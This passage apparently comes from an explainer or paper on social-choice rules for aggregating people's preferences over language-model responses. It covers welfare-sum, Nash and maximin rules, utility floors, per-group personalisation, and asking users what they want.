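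In calculations for 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, maximising the sum, standard reward learning and following a randomly chosen person's preferences each left some people worse off than a model that chose at random. Floors limited these losses, but raising them lowered the average, mostly because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to satisfy without making others worse off.

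These figures come from preferences fitted to each person's choices, not from newly trained language models. The fitting gives larger utilities to people who choose more consistently, so they may count for more in the sum even if they have no more at stake. A developer would need to decide how to compare people's utilities before treating a floor as equal protection.

### Different answers for different groups

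Each of these rules selects one policy that treats every user alike. If a chatbot could tell which group a user belonged to, it could give A to open users and C to cautious ones. If people care only about the answers they receive, the groups' utilities would be 7.4 and 4. This outcome has a higher sum and product than any single response, and the same minimum as C.

A tool can find out what users want by asking them. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) studies how the tool's best questions and answers depend on whether it maximises the sum of users' utilities, Nash welfare or the lowest utility. The paper applies each of these rules to what users actually receive, so a user who gets a bad answer because the tool didn't ask still counts as badly served.

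Personalisation works less well when the groups disagree about harm to others. A cautious person may object to anyone receiving the full list of amounts in A. Asking each user what they want doesn't resolve that disagreement, so the developer still has to decide how much weight to give people outside the conversation.
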